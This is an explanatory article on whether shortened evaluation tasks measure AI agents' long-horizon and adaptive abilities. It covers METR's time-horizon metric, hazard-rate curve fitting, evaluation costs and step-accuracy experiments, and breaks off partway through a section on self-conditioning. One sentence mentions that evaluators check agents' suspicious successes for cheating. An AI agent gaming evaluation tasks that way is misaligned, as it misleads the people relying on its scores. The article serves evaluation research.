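# Do shortened evaluation tasks still measure long-horizon and adaptive AI abilities?

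## What it means to shorten an evaluation task

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. For years, most evaluations of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consisted of questions with known answers. A model's score on MMLU, released in 2020, is its share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law. Companies now use the same kind of model to repair software, run experiments and process documents. These jobs can take hours, and evaluators want to know how well the models do them. Because long jobs are expensive to reproduce in a test, evaluators often run a shorter task and use the result to estimate how well a model would do the full job. The reliability of that estimate depends on what they cut from the job.

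### Agents, harnesses and tasks

An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by using tools in a loop. For example, it might read a file, run a command and use the output to choose its next action, continuing until it stops or reaches a limit. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, supplies the tools and memory and enforces the limits. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the same tasks in two harnesses and found mean scores of 0.680 and 0.809. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) also makes this point about agents that work by typing commands.

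*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, defines a task as a desired end state and a criterion for checking that the agent has reached it. A task is verifiable if a program can apply the criterion and score the result as right or wrong. The same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators have it attempt the task several times independently and report the share of these runs that succeed. Each run has a budget, which is the time, money or tokens the agent may spend. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token.

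The full task is the realistic task whose performance the evaluator wants to know about. A shortened task is a cheaper version of it, with fewer steps, less time, less context or only some of its parts. Shortening a task most risks losing two things it was meant to measure. The first is performance on long-horizon tasks, which need many steps that depend on one another. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a hundred independent renames in a program with a change that has to pass from a database's design through its storage to the programs that use it. The database change may have fewer stages, but each depends on the one before. The second is adaptive ability, which means changing one's approach within a task in response to feedback, surprises or new requirements.

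METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave an early practical reason to worry about dependent steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single action.

### An example: 400 invoices

Suppose an agent has to reconcile 400 supplier invoices, checking each against a company's orders and payments and entering it correctly in the accounts. The opening instructions include a few standing rules, for instance that any invoice above a certain sum needs a second signature. After the 100th invoice, a reviewer tells the agent to stop entering delivery charges as goods. At the 150th, a supplier switches to a new invoice format in which the total now includes tax. A clerk would need about three minutes per invoice, so the full task is about 20 hours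 of human work. The shortened task is the first ten invoices, which would take a clerk about half an hour.

The ten invoices measure the agent's step accuracy, the probability that it gets one step right, under the easiest conditions in the job. The most obvious loss is repetition. An agent that makes one mistake in 200 invoices will get through ten without error about 19 times in 20, but will make two mistakes on average in the full 400. The short task also omits the reviewer's correction, so the evaluator does not learn whether the agent would apply it to invoice 101 or, harder still, keep applying it until invoice 390. It omits the new format too, and an agent that overlooked that change could misread every later total from that supplier. The standing rules are never more than ten invoices old in the short task, whereas by the 390th invoice the harness may have summarised or dropped the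 text that contained them.

In statistics, the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ten invoices let us estimate it for the opening stretch, but in the example there is reason to expect it to jump at invoice 101 and again at invoice 150.

### Why evaluators shorten tasks

The first consideration is running cost. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models on a set of long tasks for command-line agents, and an average attempt took 239 steps, 9.8 million tokens, 88.9 minutes and $10.80. The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls for six runs of every task, or about 1,000 runs per model, which would cost nearly $11,000 at that price. Some experiments cost far more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one in which METR allowed up to $10,000 per run.

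Testing people costs more than testing models. Evaluators pay skilled workers to attempt tasks so they can measure how hard the tasks are for humans, and Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 2,529 hours of such attempts. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts METR's minimum rate at $50 an hour. At that rate, a single attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and METR has to find an experienced programmer who is free for a month. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) called both task construction and human timing "super expensive". The expense shows in the enlarged task suite that METR (2026) released a week later, where only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times and the other 26 had estimates.

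Someone also has to score the result. A program can check ten invoices against an answer key in a second, but no program can decide whether a research plan is good, and graders' hours cost money too. METR has begun to include work that people must score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest results, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, one of the new tasks has models design AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Such tasks are rare in test suites because experts have to score the work of every new model.

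New models appear often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and according to Lee, METR's time-horizon estimate for it was twice that of the previous leader, a model only two months old. A METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious successes for cheating. METR can't cover every release, and in May 2026 it still had no time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7.

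### Ways of shortening

The invoice example shortens the task by cutting repetitions from 400 to ten. This mainly removes evidence about reliability, though the cut is appealing because the 11th invoice looks so much like the tenth. That evidence is hard to get elsewhere. METR estimates that measuring performance at a 99% success rate would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length.

A smaller budget keeps all 400 invoices in the task but stops the agent after, say, an hour. Every evaluation has some limit, so this kind of shortening is a matter of degree and easy to overlook. Agents in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* often ran out of time after making partial progress, and such failures may reflect the time limit as much as the agent's ability. METR checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens.

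An evaluator can also test one part of the job alone, such as the invoices in the new format. But isolating a part can remove some of the difficulty. An agent that receives ten invoices with a note about their format no longer has to notice that the format changed. Peng and colleagues make the same point about software, where naming the goal of a stage gives the agent information it would otherwise have had to find.

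An evaluator can shorten a task by starting the agent from a prepared midpoint, so that it does only the later work. For example, the evaluator enters the first 150 invoices correctly and the agent starts at the 151st. METR did something like this in the expensive experiment above, where agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They started from the 78th record of a public competition, after volunteers had already done most of the optimising. The agent then builds on correct work instead of its own, and this can matter a great deal. Peng and colleagues cite SWE-Milestone, a software benchmark on which agents scored roughly 80% or higher when each stage began from a correct state, but at best 38% when they had to build on their own code throughout. Part of that gap is ordinary accumulation of errors over many stages, but we can't tell how large a part from these two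 figures alone.

A less conspicuous way to shorten a task is to clean up its specification. The evaluator writes down every rule and removes complications such as contradictory emails or a half-remembered agreement with one supplier, so that a stranger could do the task. This saves time because much of real work goes into finding out what is wanted. It also makes the agent resemble a newcomer more than someone who already knows the work. METR describes its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. On a set of METR's software changes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Cleaned-up tasks are also easier than real work in other ways. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of differences: a program does the scoring, no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce,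 and few tasks punish mistakes.

The most drastic cut replaces the work with a question-and-answer test. For example, instead of reconciling invoices, the model picks the correct entry for one invoice from four options. Kwa and colleagues used 66 single-step items of 1 to 30 seconds to represent short pieces of a developer's work. In one, the model has to pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names. They used these items to measure models from before 2023, which could do little else. Such an item tests knowledge that the job requires, but it gives the model nothing to keep track of or recover from.

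In practice evaluators combine these cuts, and a ten-invoice test with tidy instructions and a ten-minute limit contains three of them.

Running fewer tasks differs from shortening each task because every task stays whole. Kwa and colleagues used 97 untrimmed tasks from HCAST, a larger collection of software tasks. A small set makes the results noisier. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. Adding tasks would reduce this serious error, but no number of ten-invoice tests will show what an agent does at invoice 150. Sometimes tasks can be left out with almost no loss. The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solves 94% of tasks of roughly 16 minutes to an hour, so its 98% on the 82 tasks under four minutes adds next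 to no information.

### Four meanings of length

"Shorter" needs a unit, and evaluators use at least four.

Human time is how long a skilled person needs to complete a task. METR applies it only to coherent units of work. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. By the same rule, if the 400 invoices were unrelated, they would be a three-minute task done 400 times, even though they take the clerk 20 hours. They are one long task because the corrections, the new format and the standing rules connect them.

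The number of necessary steps is the smallest number of effective actions that would finish the task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) calls this the intrinsic horizon and varies it to see how failures change. It excludes wasted actions, so a short task does not count as long just because an agent repeats the same failed command. However, it is hard to establish because someone has to know the best solution. It also does not track how long the task would take a person. One command can modify hundreds of files, and an agent that writes a good matching program may need a few dozen actions for 400 invoices.

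Token counts are easy to record, but they depend heavily on the model, so a task has no fixed length in tokens. On one task in *LongHorizon-Harness*, Claude Opus 4.7 used 4.9 million tokens, while a weaker model used 97.2 million in the same harness.

Clock time is how long a run takes. It varies with the speed of the provider's computers, so METR does not report it, though it notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A job that takes a clerk 20 hours might take an agent an hour or two.

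None of the four captures how deeply the steps depend on one another, so Peng and colleagues want benchmarks to report the depth of the dependency chain separately from the amount of work. Chen and colleagues also warn against confusing a long-horizon task with a long context (how many tokens a model can take in at once) or long-term memory (whether information persists from one step or session to later ones). A harness that summarises as it goes can let a model work through a long task with a short context, though the summaries may omit a rule the model still needs.

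### The time horizon

Researchers now usually measure a task's length by how long it takes a human, largely because of METR's time horizon metric. An agent's time horizon is the human completion time at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

To estimate 50% time horizons, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks that take humans between one second and 30 hours, and had skilled people attempt most of them. They defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful human times, or estimated it where there were none. Each agent attempted every task about eight times, and the researchers scored each attempt as a success or failure, using human performance as the pass mark for tasks scored on a scale. For each agent, they then fitted an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. The curve falls as tasks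 get longer, and the agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it crosses 50%.

GPT-5, from OpenAI, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours. Horizons are shorter when more reliability is required, and in Kwa and colleagues' data the 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found it 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

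The exact time-horizon figures are disputed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. Human time is nonetheless now also used to measure tasks outside test suites. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups the company's own research tasks by estimated hours of human work.

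### What the shortened task has to preserve

Task fidelity is the degree to which results on the shortened task support the same conclusions as results on the full task. It therefore depends on which conclusion the evaluator wants to draw.

A firm choosing between two agents to process its invoices wants a ranking. The ten-invoice test can give inaccurate scores for both agents and still rank them correctly. The ranking is at risk when the agents differ in something the shortened test leaves out, for instance when the agent that reads invoices slightly better also ignores the reviewer.

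Predicting a success rate requires a further assumption about the part of the task that the agent never saw. The agent that makes one mistake in 200 invoices gets through ten without error in about 95% of runs. It would get through all 400 without error in about 13% of runs if its mistakes were independent and equally likely throughout, but in this example that assumption is doubtful from invoice 101 onwards. Peng and colleagues separate the question of whether the complete system succeeds under realistic conditions from the question of why it fails. A short stage that evaluators can replay from the same state may be the better instrument for finding out why it fails.

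Ruling an ability out matters most in safety work, where, as Kwa and colleagues note, many developers have committed to using measurements of specific capabilities to decide which precautions a model needs. Here the evaluator wants to infer that an agent that fails the shortened task would also fail the full one. Whether that follows depends on how the task was shortened. The ten invoices are part of the 400, so if the job requires every entry to be right the first time, an agent that cannot process the ten correctly cannot do the full job. The argument weakens if the reviewer's corrections could have repaired early mistakes. Failure on a smaller budget doesn't support the same inference, because an agent that ran out of tokens at invoice 60 may only have needed more tokens. If the agent passes the ten, the result neither rules the ability out nor shows that the agent has it.

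## What mathematical models say a short task can predict

An evaluator who tests ten invoices and draws a conclusion about 400 needs a rule for extrapolating to the other 390. Mathematical models that provide such rules are based on an assumption about whether and how the chance of failure changes as a task goes on. What a short task can predict depends almost entirely on that assumption.

### Independent steps

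Suppose an agent enters each invoice correctly with probability p, whatever happened on the earlier ones, and suppose a single wrong entry spoils the job. The agent gets two in a row right with probability p × p, and n in a row with probability p^n. To find how long a job it can finish at a given success rate s, set p^n equal to s and solve for n:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula under the stated assumptions that step accuracy stays constant, steps are independent, and the agent never repairs a mistake. They offer it only as an illustration, because in their experiments step accuracy fell as the task went on.

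An agent that gets 99.8% of invoices right passes the ten-invoice test in 98% of runs and completes all 400 in 45%. An agent at 99.95% passes the short test in 99.5% of runs and completes the full job in 82%. The gap between them grows from 1.5 percentage points on the short test to 37 on the full job. By the formula, the first agent has a 50% chance of getting through about 346 invoices, and the second about 1,386. When p is close to 1, this 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent with a quarter of the error rate can do a job four times as long with the same chance of success.

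Sinha and colleagues use this to explain why short benchmarks can make progress appear to stall. If each model in a series can do tasks twice as long as the one before, and the first gets a single step right half the time, their step accuracies run 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%. The gains on a one-step test shrink by about half each time, even though the length of task the models can do keeps doubling.

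### What the cut costs in runs

The difference between 98% and 99.5% is real, but the evaluator needs many runs to see it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard statistics. An observed pass rate a over n runs has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n), and the standard error of the difference between two agents is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The evaluator then picks two tolerances. The usual choice is a 5% test, which wrongly reports a difference between equally good agents one time in 20, with 80% power, which means that it detects a real difference of the expected size four times in five. With those choices, and with a and b as the two pass rates, each agent needs about

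7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

runs. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, builds the same approximation into a software package for comparing models.

For the two invoice agents, this comes to about 870 runs each on the ten-invoice test (8,700 invoices per agent) or 23 runs each on the full job (9,200 invoices per agent). The totals are close because, if steps are independent, the amount of evidence depends on how many invoices are processed, not on how they are divided into runs. The full job needs slightly more invoices only because a pass-or-fail score ignores everything after the first mistake. Scoring every invoice separately would take about 8,700 invoices per agent however the work was divided.

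So under independence, shortening the task loses almost nothing. It also saves less than it seems to, because ranking these two agents takes about 9,000 invoices per agent whether the runs are long or short. The short runs can, however, run in parallel.

The invoices would have to be different ones, though. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population, so repeating a question reduces the noise in the model's answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. In his worked example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Answering every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, answering it six times cuts it by five-ninths, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Running the same ten invoices 870 times would therefore give a precise score for those ten but a much less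 certain estimate for invoices in general.

### When the error rate changes

Suppose the agent at 99.8% meets the supplier's new format after invoice 150, and its error rate rises from 0.2% to 1%. It gets through the first 150 invoices without error in 74% of runs and through the remaining 250 in 8%, so it completes the whole job in about 6% of runs, compared with 45% if its error rate had stayed at 0.2%.

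A prediction based on the error rate can also be too low. Suppose there is no new format, but the agent checks its entries against the bank statement before it closes the accounts and catches half its errors. Its effective error rate is then 0.1%, and it completes the job in about 67% of runs. If the check comes only at the end of the full job, the steady agent, the one that the new format trips up and the one that checks its work all score 98% on the ten-invoice test, but their chances of completing the full job are 45%, 6% and 67% respectively.

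More short runs do not help here. If the new format also raises the 99.95% agent's error rate to 1%, while the 99.8% agent's rate stays the same, the first agent completes the job in under 8% of runs and the second in 45%. An evaluator who does 870 short runs of each will most likely get a statistically significant result that wrongly favours the 99.95% agent.

Whether a short test can stand in for a long task therefore depends on whether the hazard rate stays level, rises or falls as the agent works. Most attempts to measure this have used the data behind METR's time horizons, because METR has published tens of thousands of runs on tasks of very different lengths.

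### The half-life model

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the independence assumption to METR's tasks, with minutes of human time in place of steps. If the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, its success rate on a task of t minutes is exp(−λt), where λ is the hazard rate. Radioactive decay follows the same law, so the agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

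In the half-life model, an agent's horizon at one success rate determines its horizon at every other. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data Ord used, METR estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The model predicts 19 minutes at 80%, and Ord attributed the difference to noise. He fitted the curves to METR's charts without a formal statistical comparison, and he favored the half-life model partly because it is simpler, with one adjustable number per agent instead of the two in METR's S-shaped curve.

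This model is convenient for evaluators who shorten tasks, because a test at any length gives the half-life, and the half-life gives the success rate at every other length. Under the model, an agent with a half-life of one hour would finish an eight-hour task once in 256 attempts.

The human data already fitted a constant hazard poorly. People in METR's sample succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies about 6% at 12 hours, yet their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also gave a more mundane possible explanation, that the chart pools people of different ability. If each person has a constant hazard but the hazards differ, the pooled success rate declines more slowly than it would under any single constant hazard. In a footnote, he added that the same could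 happen with AI agents if some tasks are harder per minute than others.

### Log-logistic and Weibull curves

METR models the chance of success on a task of t minutes with a log-logistic curve, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. METR chose the curve as a reasonable way to fit the data, without a theory of why agents fail. The forum post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes one, which assumes that the hardest part of a task decides the outcome. In this theory, the task gets random draws in proportion to its length, the agent gets draws in proportion to its ability, and the agent succeeds if the highest draw is one of its own. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent's chance of success is its share of the draws, which gives the log-logistic curve with β equal to 1. The slopes fitted to METR's AI models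 ran from 0.71 to 1.13, so the theory does about as well as the half-life model. Ord replied in the comments that he saw constant hazard as a first approximation for other models to beat.

If the hazard of failure is constant, any tenth of a job is as good a sample as any other. But if success depends on the hardest part, a tenth of the job is informative mainly when it contains that part, and the first ten invoices rarely include it.

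Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for modelling the lifetimes of machines and patients. It gives the probability of success as exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale and the shape κ determines how the hazard changes over time. When κ = 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. When κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a part that wears out. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls, as it does for newborns after the first days of life. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest, and about 0.37 for people. With each doubling of elapsed time, the hazard drops by about a quarter at κ = 0.6 and by about a third at κ = 0.37.

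The next month, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate because of this analysis. He was persuaded by the shape parameter, which was significantly below 1 for every AI model, rather than by the better fit, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits somewhat better. If he is right, the half-life model underestimates success rates on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and overestimates them on shorter ones.

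An agent whose 50% horizon is exactly one hour illustrates how much the choice of curve matters. By construction, all three curves give this agent a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 0.4% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 11% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 9% |

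The data don't clearly favor either curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted seven AI models better and the log-logistic fitted seven others better, with a slight overall edge to the log-logistic. The curves nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the evidence is, but diverge at the ends. According to Ord, the fitted Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. Hamilton estimated that distinguishing the curves on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 such tasks, while METR has 228 tasks of all lengths.

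Results on short tasks can distort the estimate for long ones. In a March 2026 note, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although this only improved the model's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The log-logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few real failures there make the fitted slope shallower, and the curve then crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR fitted the curve in eleven other ways, estimates of this model's horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. A log-logistic curve with one slope shared by all the AI models best predicted results on held-out tasks, and several others, including the Weibull, came close.

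### Why the curve cannot show how risk changes within a task

In all these fits, researchers compared success on short tasks with success on other, longer tasks, and interpreted the difference as showing how hazard changes during one long task. None of them observed an agent's hazard falling during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) shows that the comparison does not justify this interpretation.

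Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but half the tasks at each length are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. On one-hour tasks it succeeds 84% of the time on the easy ones and 25% on the hard ones, which averages to 55%. The average is 38% on two-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard fitted to the one-hour result would give 30% and 9%. An analyst who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, since 45% of the remaining runs seem to fail in the first hour, 29% in the second and about 19% in each of the next two. The apparent hazard falls because most runs on hard tasks fail early, so almost all the runs that last four hours are on easy tasks.

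A mix of tasks with different constant hazard rates can exactly reproduce a log-logistic success curve. Suppose the hazard rate λ varies across tasks with density h·exp(−hλ), so that low rates are common and high ones rare. Each task has success rate exp(−λt), and averaging over λ gives h/(h + t), which is the log-logistic curve with β equal to 1. Zhao proves that every log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less, and every Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less, is an average of constant-hazard tasks. No amount of data on the average curve could distinguish such a mix from tasks that each follow the curve themselves, because both predict the same average.

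Zhao also allows the hazard to change during a task. Each task has its own difficulty Z, and the agent's success rate on it is exp(−Z(t/s)^k). The exponent k plays the same role within a task that κ played across tasks, so the hazard rises as the agent works if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Zhao shows that some spread of difficulties will reproduce a given log-logistic curve for any k of at least β, but not for any smaller k. For a Weibull curve, the minimum is κ. Hamilton's shape of 0.6 therefore implies only that k is at least 0.6, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising steeply. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, which an analyst following Hamilton and Ord would take as a clear sign of falling risk.

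This ambiguity applies when β is 1 or less. For a log-logistic curve, this happens exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so the ambiguity applies there.

Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so a mixture of this kind is more than a mathematical possibility. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which tasks with the same human time can differ in difficulty. It estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes on a randomly chosen task, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. A statistician who works with METR disputed the second number, commenting that a similar model of their own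 had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suggested that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as differences in difficulty. METR reports that these errors are large, with 80% of its estimates falling within a factor of four of the true time. Zhao's argument hardly depends on how much of the spread comes from difficulty and how much from timing errors, because the curve averages over dissimilar tasks either way.

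### What repeated runs add

A single run per task cannot distinguish a changing hazard from a mixture of tasks of different difficulty, but two runs of the same task can, at least within Zhao's model. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), and the runs are independent, then it succeeds twice with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k). Doubling the exponent is equivalent to multiplying the task's length by 2^(1/k). Averaged over all tasks, the chance of two successes at length t therefore equals the chance of one success at length 2^(1/k) × t, whatever the spread of difficulties.

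An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has a shorter task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding twice in a row. If that length is one hour, k is 1 and the hazard is constant. If it is 85 minutes, k is 2 and the hazard rises. If it is 30 minutes, k is one half and the hazard falls.

Closer agreement between runs points to a rising hazard because it is a sign that tasks differ more from one another. GPT-5, for example, always solved about a third of METR's tasks around two hours long and never solved another third, so most of the variation lies between tasks. This variation flattens the average curve of success against task length. For the curve to be as steep as METR observes despite this, success on each individual task has to fall sharply with length, which means a high k.

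In METR's data, a model's repeated runs on the same task usually all succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian found this in 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs at the fitted success rates. Zhao also draws on a preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the hazard were constant, it would be four times shorter.

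Zhao extends the argument to hazards that do not follow the Weibull form, using the horizontal gap between the one-success curve and the two-success curve, measured in doublings of task length. If the average hazard (the accumulated risk divided by the time so far) never rises during a task, the gap is at least one doubling everywhere. A gap reliably below one doubling is therefore evidence against a constant or steadily falling hazard. It does not show that the hazard rises at every point, only that the hazard does not behave as Hamilton and Ord supposed.

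### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied this to both of METR's public releases of run-level data. The older release has 170 tasks and the newer one has 228, but they share 155, so their results don't independently confirm each other. In the main analyses of either release, no AI model's 95% interval for the gap lay entirely above one doubling. The repeated runs therefore don't show a falling hazard, though Zhao describes this only as a failure to detect one.

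The evidence for a rising hazard is strongest among the best models, those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. The older release has five of these, and for all five the interval for the gap lies below one doubling, the value that a constant hazard predicts. GPT-5 has an estimated gap of 0.30 doublings, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. Its 50% horizon in this fit is about two hours, so it succeeds twice in a row half the time at a task length of about 98 minutes, compared with the 60 that a constant hazard predicts. The evidence from the newer release is less clear. Nine of its ten strong models have intervals below one when Zhao uses all pairs of runs, but none does when he restricts the analysis to tasks that people had completed while being timed. The cause of the difference is unknown.

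These results hold only under conditions that METR's data cannot confirm. The most worrying condition is that runs of the same task must be independent. Two runs launched together may hit the same server fault or make nearly identical choices, and then agree for reasons unrelated to the task. Such agreement biases the estimate towards a rising hazard. To reduce this bias, Zhao also compared only runs from different batches, counting a gap of more than an hour between start times as the start of a new batch. The figures for the five models above come from those pairs, and in the newer release three of the five strong models that allow the comparison still had intervals below one. Comparing across batches helps against faults within a batch, but not against causes of agreement that persist across batches. In the older release, an extra correlation between runs of 0.57 to 0.77, depending on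 the model, would return the estimates to a constant hazard. Such values are large, but Zhao's test for extra correlation within batches is too weak to exclude them.

The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. This is a strong assumption for METR's suite, because the tasks of a few seconds and the tasks of several hours come from different collections, and leaving out some of the collections did not settle whether it holds. The method further assumes that the overall curve is log-logistic and that how often METR ran a task is unrelated to how hard the task is. Random error in the human times, by contrast, widens the estimated gap and so makes a rising hazard harder to find.

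If Zhao's mathematical model is right, three successes in a row should give the same estimate of k as two. Zhao checked this, and the estimates agreed for most AI models but differed significantly for five of the 20 in the newer release and three of the 31 in the older. Some of the mathematical model's assumptions are therefore probably wrong for some agents, and the intervals don't account for that or for the number of agents. Zhao's result seems strong enough to overturn the claim that hazards fall, but too weak to establish that they rise.

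### The first t minutes

Even if every condition held, using k to infer what happens inside a task would require another assumption. Zhao's prefix assumption is that a task that takes a person t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer task. Without it, a high k shows only that longer tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people, and can't be used to infer how an agent performs in its seventh hour of work. The pattern may arise because people who write eight-hour tasks put harder problems in them, or because errors accumulate as the agent works. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because METR never observed the same task at two lengths.

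There are good reasons to doubt the prefix assumption for METR's tasks. A 30-minute task in the suite is a complete job, with its own instructions and finished product. An agent may spend the first 30 minutes of an eight-hour task just reading code, and a misunderstanding at that stage might not cause problems until the sixth hour. A prefix also leaves out any checking and repair the agent does before handing in its work.

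The ten-invoice test is a prefix of the full job because those invoices are its first half-hour. However, an evaluator cannot use METR's curve to predict success on all 400 invoices from success on the first ten. The curve relates success on whole half-hour tasks to success on whole 20-hour tasks, and the short tasks are not parts of the long ones. A two-hour time horizon therefore does not show whether an agent would still be applying the reviewer's correction two hours into the job. Zhao proposes cutting one task at several lengths and running it repeatedly at each, with errors planted in some runs to see whether the agent recovers.

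## Experiments that make the same task longer

METR's short and long tasks are different tasks, so its data cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Experimenters can separate the two by building a task out of identical steps and changing only the number of steps. If accuracy falls as the task grows, the cause is the length itself or something that grows with it, such as the amount of text the model has to keep track of. These tasks are less realistic, because few jobs consist of one simple operation repeated hundreds of times.

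### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn (one message to the model and its reply), the researchers sent one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The dictionary stayed in the conversation and the words came in a fixed order, so the model needed no outside knowledge or planning.

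The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and three of Google's Gemma 3, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model that stayed at 99% accuracy on each turn would have had an even chance of completing about 69. A one-turn test would have given five of the seven models similar scores, although the larger ones went considerably longer without a mistake than the smaller ones.

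Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. The researchers marked a turn correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, even if that total was wrong, so accumulated errors do not explain the drop. Some models that were perfect for 100 turns became steadily less accurate when the conversation continued, so even a fairly long test can miss the decline.

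The researchers also tested each operation alone. Over long runs, models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up each number. An evaluator who shortened this task by testing its parts separately would have found almost nothing wrong.

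### Self-conditioning

Turn accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills with the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors and measuring accuracy on turn 100.

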